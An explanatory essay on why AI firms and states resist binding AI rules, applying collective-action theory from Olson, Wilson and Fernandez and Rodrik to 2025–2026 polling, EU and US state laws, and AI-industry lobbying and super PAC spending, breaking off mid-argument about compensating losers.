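# Why AI firms and states resist new rules: collective-action failure and vested interests in AI governance

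## Wide support for AI rules, few binding ones: the problem and the terms

AI governance is the body of laws, official standards and company promises that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the recent debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most Americans tell pollsters they want stricter rules for AI, and the heads of some of these companies have asked for a slowdown so that the law can catch up. Yet by December 2026 few binding rules applied to frontier developers anywhere, and most of those required companies to describe their precautions without setting a standard for them.

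### Opinion and law

A Reuters/Ipsos survey that ended on 5 October 2026 found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. When the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about what government had done so far, 65% of respondents and 53% of Republicans said "too little", while 8% of respondents said "too much", according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that 64% of adults in an October AP-NORC poll held that view, and that leaders of frontier developers were also calling for a slowdown.

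Americans agree less on how to regulate AI than on whether to. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% said safe development mattered more than staying ahead of the world, and 23% said the opposite. But most respondents to a CBS/YouGov poll that month thought the US must develop AI faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Voters split 51 to 49 on whether to coordinate with other countries, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). They were also divided on who should oversee AI in a December 2025 Fox survey, where 28% chose the industry itself, 26% the states and 24% Congress, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

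Survey respondents can also favour stricter regulation without giving anything up or backing a particular bill. Votes are better evidence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November midterm elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. That figure combines worry about models with anger about electricity bills. The surveys therefore indicate wide American demand for some rule, but no agreement on who should write it or what it should say.

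The European Union has gone furthest in legislating on AI. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission can also inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Its position is weak if the signatories of an open letter are right that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

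Three American states have enacted laws on frontier AI, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can bring a fine of $1 million, and later ones $3 million, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A proposed follow-up would add independent audits and perhaps limits on computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

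Congress has passed nothing comparable. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and incident reports and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two authors was still rewriting it in November. The table's EU and American rows are current to early December 2026, and its British and Chinese rows to September.

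| Jurisdiction | Status | What frontier developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU | In force | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of training content; further duties for models with systemic risk |
| EU | Adopted, not yet applied | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which an amending law put off to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US, federal | Absent | Nothing binding; a voluntary accord of September 2026 states no consequences for a company that ignores it |
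| US, California | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| US, New York | Adopted, applies from 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework and transparency reports, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| US, Illinois | Adopted, applies from the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus independent audits of compliance |
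| UK | Absent | No frontier statute; the AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by agreement with developers |
| China | In force for services to the public; no dedicated frontier statute | Pass a security assessment and register generative services |

None of these laws makes a developer obtain a licence before it trains a model.

### The basic terms

The status quo means the rules, or absence of rules, that apply if nobody acts. For example, if Congress does nothing in 2027, American developers will operate under state laws and their own promises. A reform is any change that puts binding limits or duties on developers or states, whether or not the change is good.

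A public good benefits people whether or not they have paid for it, and one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. Street lighting is the standard example, and a lower chance of an AI disaster is another. Public goods attract free riders, who benefit without contributing. A developer free rides when it relies on a rival's published safety research and funds none itself.

Free riding is one cause of collective-action problems, in which actors who each do what is best for themselves produce a result they all like less than one they could have reached together. For example, the shopkeepers in a town might all prefer to rest on Sundays but open anyway because each expects the others to open. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing only its own choice. An owner who closed alone would lose more in sales than the day off was worth to him. This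 can last even if nobody in the town is greedy or badly informed. A law that closed every shop on Sundays would give the owners the day off they wanted, which none of them could have achieved by acting alone.

### Responsible development as a collective-action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, made an early and full application of these ideas to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They began with the ordinary reasons a company spends money on product safety: customers pay more for safe products, courts award damages for unsafe ones, and regulators impose penalties. All three incentives looked weaker for AI than for most goods. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a neural network, and developers can barely measure it. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster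 would exceed any company's ability to pay.

Competition makes matters worse. Suppose coming first is worth more than coming second, and second more than third. If one company cuts its safety spending to move faster, its expected rank rises and its rivals' ranks fall, so they cut too. Once all have cut, their ranks are roughly what they were at the start, but their systems are riskier. In the extreme, they can keep cutting until even the winner gains almost nothing.

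This argument requires at least a moderate advantage for the first mover, and Askell and colleagues conceded that latecomers to a market often do better because they can copy the leader's research and wait for the rules to settle. They also noted that the pharmaceutical industry values speed but hasn't raced to the bottom on safety. The explanation they found most plausible was that regulation, liability and other pressures had already raised the industry's minimum level of safety. So the race results from weak rules and also makes stronger ones harder to adopt.

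They named five conditions that help companies cooperate: trust between them, large shared gains from cooperation, small losses for a company that shows restraint when the others don't, small gains for one that cheats, and large shared losses if everybody cheats. From these they drew four strategies, which were correcting false beliefs about AI development (the belief that rivals are bound to cheat would be one), collaborating on research, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding adherence to safety standards. Cooperation in their sense leaves the companies free to compete on everything except safety. They also pointed out that some collective-action problems among firms, such as price wars, benefit the public, which is why antitrust law protects competition.

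The weakest part of the argument is its assumption about motive. Responsible development is a collective-action problem for the companies only if they would prefer to build safer systems than competition allows. The authors wrote that they believed many would, but they were employees of a company that this belief flattered. If a developer is content with the risk it runs, nothing is stopping it from getting what it wants, and the risk is a problem only for others.

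Two years later, Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum reviewed the scattered literature on the idea. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), a summary of their paper, separates cases in which individual and common interests mostly align, such as agreement on a shared technical platform, from competitive races, in which they diverge. Interests are easiest to reconcile over goods that do not run out and that a seller can withhold from people who do not pay. Protection from an AI catastrophe does not run out either, but no developer can withhold it from non-payers, so a cautious company has no one it can charge for it. De Neufville and Baum considered government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the community concerned, and judged that none of these remedies would work in every case.

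### Who gains from present arrangements

Loose rules save frontier developers time, because they can release a model when they judge it ready. An early release brings customers who find it hard to switch and a first claim on scarce chips and researchers. Chipmakers gain sales, and investors get a quicker return. For example, after months of lobbying by the chief executive of Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, the US government agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped.

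Governments hope for growth, tax revenue and a lead over rival states. The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal budget through 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax from faster adoption. The figure rests on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes. Regulators gain least, perhaps only a lighter workload, since a small office saves labour by accepting what companies tell it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, found the EU's supervision of them "very cooperative" until August 2026 (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

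The public gains useful products from AI, but some people who benefit also think it harms society. In an ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, 57% of Americans said that AI was bad for society and 50% said that it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, so at least 7% must have said both. If one of these people stopped using AI, they would lose the benefit without removing the harm they see.

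### Three reasons for a blocked reform

When an actor with something to gain from the status quo fails to support a reform, the explanation may be any of these:

1. The actor loses by the reform.
2. The actor wants the reform but cannot safely move first.
3. The organisation's own rewards pull it away from what it says it wants.

In the town with the Sunday shops, an owner who earns half his week's takings from Sunday visitors would lose money under a closing law. Another owner wants a day off but cannot close first because she fears losing customers. A cooperative founded to give shop workers a decent life may open on Sundays because it pays its managers a bonus on weekly takings, although its members never voted to put takings before rest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes a similar distinction, listing corporate indifference, race dynamics and coordination failure as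 separate factors that make AI risks worse, though a race is itself a kind of coordination failure.

A company may resist an AI rule because it cannot act before its rivals do, or because it would lose from the reform itself. The best single test for telling these companies apart is to offer a rule that binds every competitor at once, with inspections. The first kind will support the rule and the second will oppose it. Askell and colleagues explain why by quoting Douglas Heckathorn's distinction between people's preferences about their own conduct and their preferences about the conduct of others. A company that merely cannot go first wants to stay free as long as its rivals are free, but it also wants a rule for all. A company that would lose from the reform does not want that rule, though compensation might end its opposition.

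The cooperative is harder to identify, because its board may sincerely support the closing law while its managers lobby against it. The evidence is inside the organisation: what it pays and promotes people for, whether its lobbyists argue for the positions its leaders take in public, and whether its conduct changes once the outside pressure lifts. If the cooperative still opened on Sunday when every rival was shut, competition could not explain its decision.

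Public statements are weak evidence of why an actor opposes a rule, since one that simply loses by the rule has every reason to talk like one that is waiting for its rivals. In the dispute over American state laws, for example, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, said in December that preemption, a federal rule that overrides state rules, "is not really an objective" for its own sake, and that the aim was one harmonised national approach. Someone who only dislikes a patchwork should welcome a strict rule that is the same everywhere. The original FRONTIER Act came fairly close to that, with audits, incident reports and a bar on new state duties in those areas. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that a sponsor's office quoted in praise of the bill, but this is weak evidence of its view,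 since many groups stay out of press releases.

The test is also limited because a national law never binds every competitor. An American developer can always object that the law doesn't bind Chinese developers, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether the objection is sincere. A company may also have several reasons to resist at once. It may stand to lose revenue under a rule, fear its rivals and pay its staff for speed, in which case a treaty that removed the fear of rivals would still leave the reform blocked.

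## Why a few large losers outweigh many small gainers

An industry can often block a reform that would hurt it, even when far more people would gain and their total gains would exceed the industry's losses. Mancur Olson, an American economist, gave the best-known explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that large groups mostly fail to organise because each member does better by leaving the work and expense to others. Many political scientists of his time had assumed that people with a common interest would organise to pursue it, so larger groups would have more political weight.

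### Olson's condition

A law is a public good for the group it helps, so each member compares the cost of a campaign with only his own share of the benefit. If C is the cost, V is the law's value to the whole group, and F is the member's share of that value, he will pay for the campaign only if F × V is greater than C. The group as a whole would want the campaign whenever V is greater than C. In a group of n equal members, F is 1/n, so the larger the group, the more V must exceed C before any member will pay.

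Suppose an AI safety rule is worth $100 to each of 100 million people and costs five firms $1 billion each. The benefits total $10 billion and the costs $5 billion, so the country would be $5 billion better off with the rule. Suppose also that either side can spend $20 million on a campaign that shifts the chance of enactment by ten percentage points in its favor. For one firm, a ten-point cut in the chance of losing $1 billion is worth $100 million, five times the price of the campaign, so it would pay the full amount even if the other four firms gave nothing. For one citizen, a ten-point rise in the chance of gaining $100 is worth only $10, so no citizen would pay for the campaign alone.

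Small donations don't remove the difficulty. A citizen who gives $20 supplies a millionth of the campaign's budget. If the effect is proportional, the donation raises the chance of enactment by one in ten million, which is worth $1,000 to all the citizens together but only a thousandth of a cent to the donor. The campaign needs only 20 cents from each person, yet each is better off keeping it, whatever the others do.

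The firms also have a free-rider problem, but a milder one. When one firm pays for the campaign, the other four gain $400 million for nothing. A firm deciding alone will stop spending when its last dollar brings it only a dollar, even though that dollar also brings the other four firms a dollar each. Olson concluded that small groups do obtain collective goods but buy too little of them, and that the largest members pay more than their share.

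Mancur Olson argued that some large groups manage to organise because they offer selective incentives, meaning rewards that go only to contributors or penalties that fall only on those who don't contribute. A professional association, for example, can sell its members cheap insurance and spend part of their dues on lobbying. Campaigners for AI safety have few such incentives to offer.

Olson's claim about group size also assumes that members are much alike. Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell objected in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988) that if a public good costs the same however many people enjoy it, a larger group may be more likely to get it. A larger group has a better chance of including a few people rich and interested enough to pay for everybody.

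### Four combinations of costs and benefits

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, used similar reasoning to classify policies in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). A policy's costs may fall on a few people or on many, and so may its benefits. Each combination produces a different kind of politics. The table groups AI proposals by who would mainly bear the costs and who would mainly benefit.

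| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight. Limits on data centres; liability to identifiable victims | Entrepreneurial politics: a law needs someone to rouse the public. Audits; strict licensing; liability for large disasters |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: the beneficiaries lobby and few others notice. Licensing that established developers can easily satisfy | Majoritarian politics: parties and public opinion decide. A testing institute paid for by general taxation |

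Audits are a fairly pure case of entrepreneurial politics, since a handful of frontier developers would bear the cost and anyone a dangerous model might harm would benefit. Wilson thought that such laws pass when a skilled advocate, often a legislator or a journalist, uses a scandal or crisis to put opponents on the defensive. Liability is harder to classify. The parents of a child harmed by a chatbot have a large and obvious stake, as do their lawyers, but the future victims of a large disaster don't know that they will be victims. The classification of licensing depends on its design, since an expensive licence may benefit the firms that already hold one by keeping out new competitors.

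Data centres are different because the people affected know that they live near one. They may face noise, heavy water use and higher electricity bills, while the builders stand to lose large investments. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on 3 November 2026. Congress, meanwhile, has passed no audit law. The contrast fits Wilson's table, but ballot measures also let voters bypass the legislature, where lobbyists work, and this may explain as much of the contrast as the size of the stakes does.

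### Who lobbies Congress on AI

If Olson is right, firms should do most of the lobbying on AI. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) wrote *Generative Influence* for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules. They searched federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles, and found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, worked on these subjects at least once in 2025, up from 11% in 2022. When they counted a lobbyist once for every client, companies and their trade groups had 5,016 lobbyists, while unions, universities and advocacy groups had 1,094, or 18% of the total. The US Chamber of Commerce employed the most, with 91.

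These numbers support Olson's account of who organises, but they overstate how one-sided the contest over safety rules is. The count includes hospitals, retailers and drug companies that mostly buy AI, and software and services firms account for less than a third of the corporate lobbyists. It also includes News Corp, a newspaper publisher that may well want stricter rules on the text developers use for training.

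Estimates of lobbying spending vary with what they cover. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Sludge (2026) reports that 11 large technology companies spent over $105 million that year on lobbying on all subjects, including AI. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) puts lobbying spending by 11 companies and their leading trade associations at $41.8 million for the first half of 2026, up 10% from a year earlier.

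Frontier developers are newer to lobbying than the older technology companies and are catching up. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, against Meta's $7.1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in total. But the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Infobae attributes the gap to differences in accounting method. Such differences make the companies hard to compare, but they don't explain why the same three filings produce two totals, so the lower figure is safer. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter,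 according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

These are small sums for the companies. Nvidia spent $2.15 million in the quarter, while investors valued it at about $6 trillion. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why firms don't spend far more on politics if the money buys policies worth billions. Free riding among firms explains part of the shortfall. The other likely reason is that the money buys less than either donors or critics believe.

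### The election committees and their donors

Super PACs gave the AI industry a second way to influence Congress. These groups may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The model was Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry funded in 2024. According to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Fairshake raised a very large fund, punished candidates who favoured rules it opposed, and helped possible allies in both parties.

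Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, began in August 2025 and wants light national regulation that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to Stan. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. The AI search company Perplexity reportedly gave $100,000. Hundreds of other AI companies would benefit from lighter rules, but a few donors with very large stakes gave nearly all the money, which is close to what Olson predicted.

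Public First, the rival network, supports stronger safeguards. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Sledge reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that none of the money went to elections. Anthropic's gift therefore does not count towards the network's campaign spending, although it could free other donors' money for campaigns.

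Acting alone, Meta put $65 million into super PACs for state candidates, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). Quartz reports that Meta presented one of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, as an answer to a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations". A second covered California. Common Dreams names two more, Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats in Illinois and Forge the Future Project for Republicans in Texas. It says these two targeted congressional races, which conflicts with the other accounts of Meta's plan. The $65 million is the amount Meta gave the committees and does not show how much they spent.

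This money also bought advertisements that were not about AI. Leading the Future's Democratic arm attacked Alex Bores, a New York legislator, over his former job at the data company Palantir and Palantir's work for the US immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, was among the network's backers. An advertiser who wants to defeat a supporter of AI rules has little reason to mention the rules if most voters like them.

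### The Bores primary and the results of 3 November

Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, sought the Democratic nomination for a US House seat in June 2026. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using federal filings, puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

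The industry removed an opponent, but the opponent's side had spent nearly twice as much, and the winner held similar views on AI. The race is therefore poor evidence that money decides elections. It may have helped the industry mainly by warning other legislators what could happen to them if they wrote a law like the RAISE Act, though no one has measured that effect.

The victory also cost the network future donations. Brockman dropped a second gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Both networks then spent much less. Sledge found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending by late October had gone to contested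 general-election races.

In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future backed won (85%), with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the count. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races (59%). These rates do not measure influence, because Leading the Future placed much of its money in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much safe seats can inflate a success rate. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

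The AI industry's largest expenditure on a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* also reports that Republicans the same network backed in Montana and North Carolina lost. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws. Public First co-founder Brad Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

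AI does not explain all the Republican losses in the 2026 midterms. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and a national swing of that size would have beaten many Republicans whatever they thought about AI. Most of the Republicans whom Public First backed in close races also lost.

Published totals for this spending range from $43 million to $250 million, mainly because some stop earlier and because they count different things. WYSU (2026) reported one of the earlier counts, while Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) adds up gifts, including money the recipients had not yet spent.

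| Total | What it counts | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $43.3 million | Spending by AI super PACs on congressional races | mid-July 2026 | WYSU |
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two main networks on primaries | late October | Sledge |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | after the election | Stan |
| About $117 million | At least $54 million by Leading the Future and over $63 million by Public First | after the election | NDTV Profit |
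| Over $180 million | Gifts to industry-linked super PACs and to groups that hide their donors | late September | Campaign Legal Center |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | mid-November | White |

The last figure is roughly the sum of $79 million for AI and $170 million for cryptocurrency. The gap between $79 million and $117 million is harder to explain. Part of it is spending on races for state office, including over $2 million on advertisements in the Florida governor's race, and Public First's total is self-reported.

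### Whether money buys policy

Electing a candidate does not guarantee the law a donor wants. Byron Donalds, whom the Florida advertisements backed, later supported state AI regulations of the kind that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, found no simple link between lobbying and policy outcomes. They followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington from 1999 to 2002 and interviewed more than 300 people involved. The side with more money won about half the time. One reason was that rich and poor organisations often fought on the same side, so coalitions were more evenly matched than their individual members. On about 60% of the issues, policy was the same at the end of the four years as at the start.

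This does not show that money is harmless. Baumgartner and his colleagues argued that existing policy already reflects the influence of groups that were strong in the past. An industry that is content with the rules does not need to win anything new, and a study that begins in 1999 will miss victories from before then.

AI developers are in an even better position. They are already largely unregulated, and they did not have to lobby for this because the technology arrived before any law on it. To stay that way, they only have to block the new rules that supporters of regulation must get passed.

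*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, found little evidence that people with middle incomes influence federal policy independently of the affluent and interest groups. Gilens and Page took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed federal policies and checked whether the government adopted each proposal within four years. One statistical model then estimated the separate effects of the views of people with middle incomes, the views of people at the 90th percentile of income, and the balance of support among major interest groups. The estimated effect was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for people with middle incomes, an estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero.

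Critics have mostly attacked the last number. Middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, so a statistical model has few cases it can use to separate their influence. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. The affluent got their way on 53% of those and the middle on 47%. Peter Enns argued in 2015 that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want even if politicians listen only to the rich, because the rich want them too. Gilens and Page's model also explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so it leaves out most of what decides whether a proposal passes.

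These criticisms do not undermine the simpler finding that when about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. A majority of that size for stricter AI rules, such as the one among Democrats in October 2026, therefore does not guarantee a law.

### Blocking a law and passing one

Opponents of a federal bill can try to stop it in committee, in floor votes in both chambers, and through the president's veto. In the Senate, they can usually hold up a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Suppose a bill faces four hurdles and its opponents have a 30% chance of stopping it at each one. It then has only a 24% chance of passing all four. For an even chance overall, its supporters would need an 84% chance at every hurdle. NDTV Profit notes, in discussing the AI political committees, that access to legislators can help a determined opponent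 stop or dilute a bill even when that opponent could not pass one of its own. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

The industry's record in Congress fits this pattern. By October 2026, members had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, about half of them aimed at reducing harms, according to the Project On Government Oversight. None has become a law that binds frontier developers in the way the state laws do. But the networks that oppose strict rules also want something new from Congress, a national framework that overrides state laws, and the same hurdles have worked against them. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, notes that the Senate removed a provision of this kind, which suggests that money alone is not enough to get legislation passed.

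This comparison is only suggestive, because Congress passes few major laws on any subject and nobody can say how many AI bills would have passed without company lobbying. The effect of lobbying is also harder to see when it succeeds early, since a legislator who expects a hard fight may never introduce the bill.

### AI companies on both sides

Public First is the hardest case to explain with Olson's theory. By the two networks' reported totals, the side that wanted stricter rules spent more than the side that opposed them. Under Olson's theory, people who would each gain only a little from a public good should not be able to outspend their opponents.

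Part of the answer is that a few rich donors and one frontier developer supplied much of the money, which is the case Oliver and Marwell had in mind. In a survey of American interest groups published in 1983, Jack Walker found that many citizen groups had similarly begun with money from foundations, wealthy individuals or the government rather than from members' dues. A donor who would pay $1 billion to lower the risk of an AI disaster can meet Olson's condition alone, even if millions of other people benefit for free.

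If a donor's moral convictions count as part of his benefit, though, almost any gift can satisfy the condition, and the theory no longer predicts much about who will give. It still predicts that the public will not pay for its own lobby, and the lobbying figures mostly support that. But no one could have used it in 2024 to predict that one leading developer would help fund the campaign for regulation while the president of another helped fund the campaign against it.

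Anthropic may also expect to profit. A company that already spends heavily on safety loses less from a rule that makes its rivals do the same, and it may gain customers who want a cautious supplier. Because Anthropic's gift cost money, it is better evidence than a speech that the company supports a rule binding every competitor. The gift doesn't show whether conviction or advantage was the stronger motive, and Anthropic could well have both.

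Both sides of the fight over audits now have organised money, which has moved it some way from Wilson's entrepreneurial politics towards ordinary interest-group politics. This helps reforms survive attacks that would once have met no organised reply. But it also lets a small number of wealthy people choose which version of AI regulation is considered, and most voters might choose a different one.

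Olson's account largely leaves out the vote. Someone who is going to the polls anyway can vote against a candidate over AI with no extra effort. Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business lobbies do best on technical matters that voters ignore and lose much of their advantage once an issue becomes prominent. In NBC's 2026 exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expected members of Congress to fear those voters more than they feared the industry's money. Members can respond by voting for a bill, but those who only want to look tough on AI can instead give speeches, hold hearings and propose bills that will never reach the floor.

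## Why people who would gain from a reform may still oppose it

In Olson's theory, people know whether a reform would help or hurt them, but the winners struggle to organise. A reform can also fail because many who would gain from it don't know that they would. The economists Fernandez and Rodrik, in *Resistance to Reform* (1991), showed that a majority may vote against a reform that would benefit a majority, even if every voter is rational, is indifferent to risk and knows how many people would gain.

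### Winners who cannot identify themselves

Rodrik, in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform* (1996), gave a simple version with 100 voters. A reform would raise the incomes of 51 people by 5 zlotys each and cut the incomes of the other 49 by 1 zloty each, for a net gain of 206 zlotys. If all the voters knew their own fate, the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49. Suppose instead that only 49 of the winners know in advance that they will win. The other 51 voters know that two of them will gain and 49 will lose, but not which two. Each of them therefore expects

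(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51 = −0.76 zlotys

All 51 vote no, and the reform fails. The example in the 1991 paper has the same structure. In it, 60% of people would gain, but only 40% know they will, and the rest each expect a small loss.

Now suppose that a government imposes the reform anyway and holds a vote on it a year later. The two lucky voters now know that they gained, so they join the other 49 winners and the reform survives by 51 votes to 49. Fernandez and Rodrik thought this explained a puzzle about trade reform in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey. Authoritarian governments there opened the economy against the wishes of businesses, which then became the policy's strongest defenders. These histories fit the model, but they could also fit a simpler explanation, that the reform created new exporters who had not existed to lobby for it beforehand.

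Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that most of them will regret. In another of the paper's examples, 30% of people gain 0.3 each and 70% lose 0.067. Only 10% know they will gain, but the other 90% also vote yes because each expects to gain 0.015 on average. Fernandez and Rodrik argued that the status quo still has the advantage over time. The losers from a bad reform know they have lost and can repeal it, but when voters reject a good reform, nobody learns who would have gained, so they keep rejecting it.

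Ciccone, in a 2004 comment on *Resistance to Reform*, replied that this bias doesn't follow from the paper's model. Workers in the model pay to move into the industry that the reform favours. Because they can't recover that money, some who would have opposed the reform had they known the cost will vote to keep it. Ciccone also noted that uncertainty can block bad reforms. If all voters are equally unsure of their own fate, they will approve a reform only when its total gains exceed its total losses, whereas a well-informed majority might approve one that brings it small gains and everyone else large losses. The example of the 100 voters still holds after his reply, but a general bias against reform is much harder to establish.

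Most Americans say they want stricter AI rules, so the model explains little about American voters. It fits companies and state governments better, because they often cannot tell how a law would affect them. Under New York's RAISE Act, for example, a developer with annual revenue of $300 million is exempt from the heavier duties today but may not be in two years. Ball (2025) argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that any threshold set at today's frontier will cover more and more models as the technology advances, eventually including those of small firms that may be unable to comply. Such a firm might benefit if customers trusted audited models more, yet still oppose a law on audits.

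Texas faced similar uncertainty over the White House's plan for a federal law that would override state AI laws. The state already prohibits the development of AI that encourages suicide or crime. Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor, said the federal plan "could knock out parts of Texas's AI code while leaving some parts standing" (Associated Press, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026). A Texas legislator who favored a single national rule could not know which of the state's rules it would override.

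### Why the winners seldom pay off the losers

The winners in Rodrik's example could easily afford to compensate the losers. This would cost 49 zlotys in total, or 0.96 per winner, and each winner would still keep 4.04. Each of the 51 uncertain voters would then have two chances in 51 of gaining 4.04 and would otherwise break even. Their expected gain would be 0.16 each, so they would all vote yes.

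But after the vote, the 51 winners are a majority, so they can keep the reform and cancel the payments. Voters who foresee this will ignore the promise, so their expected result is again −0.76.

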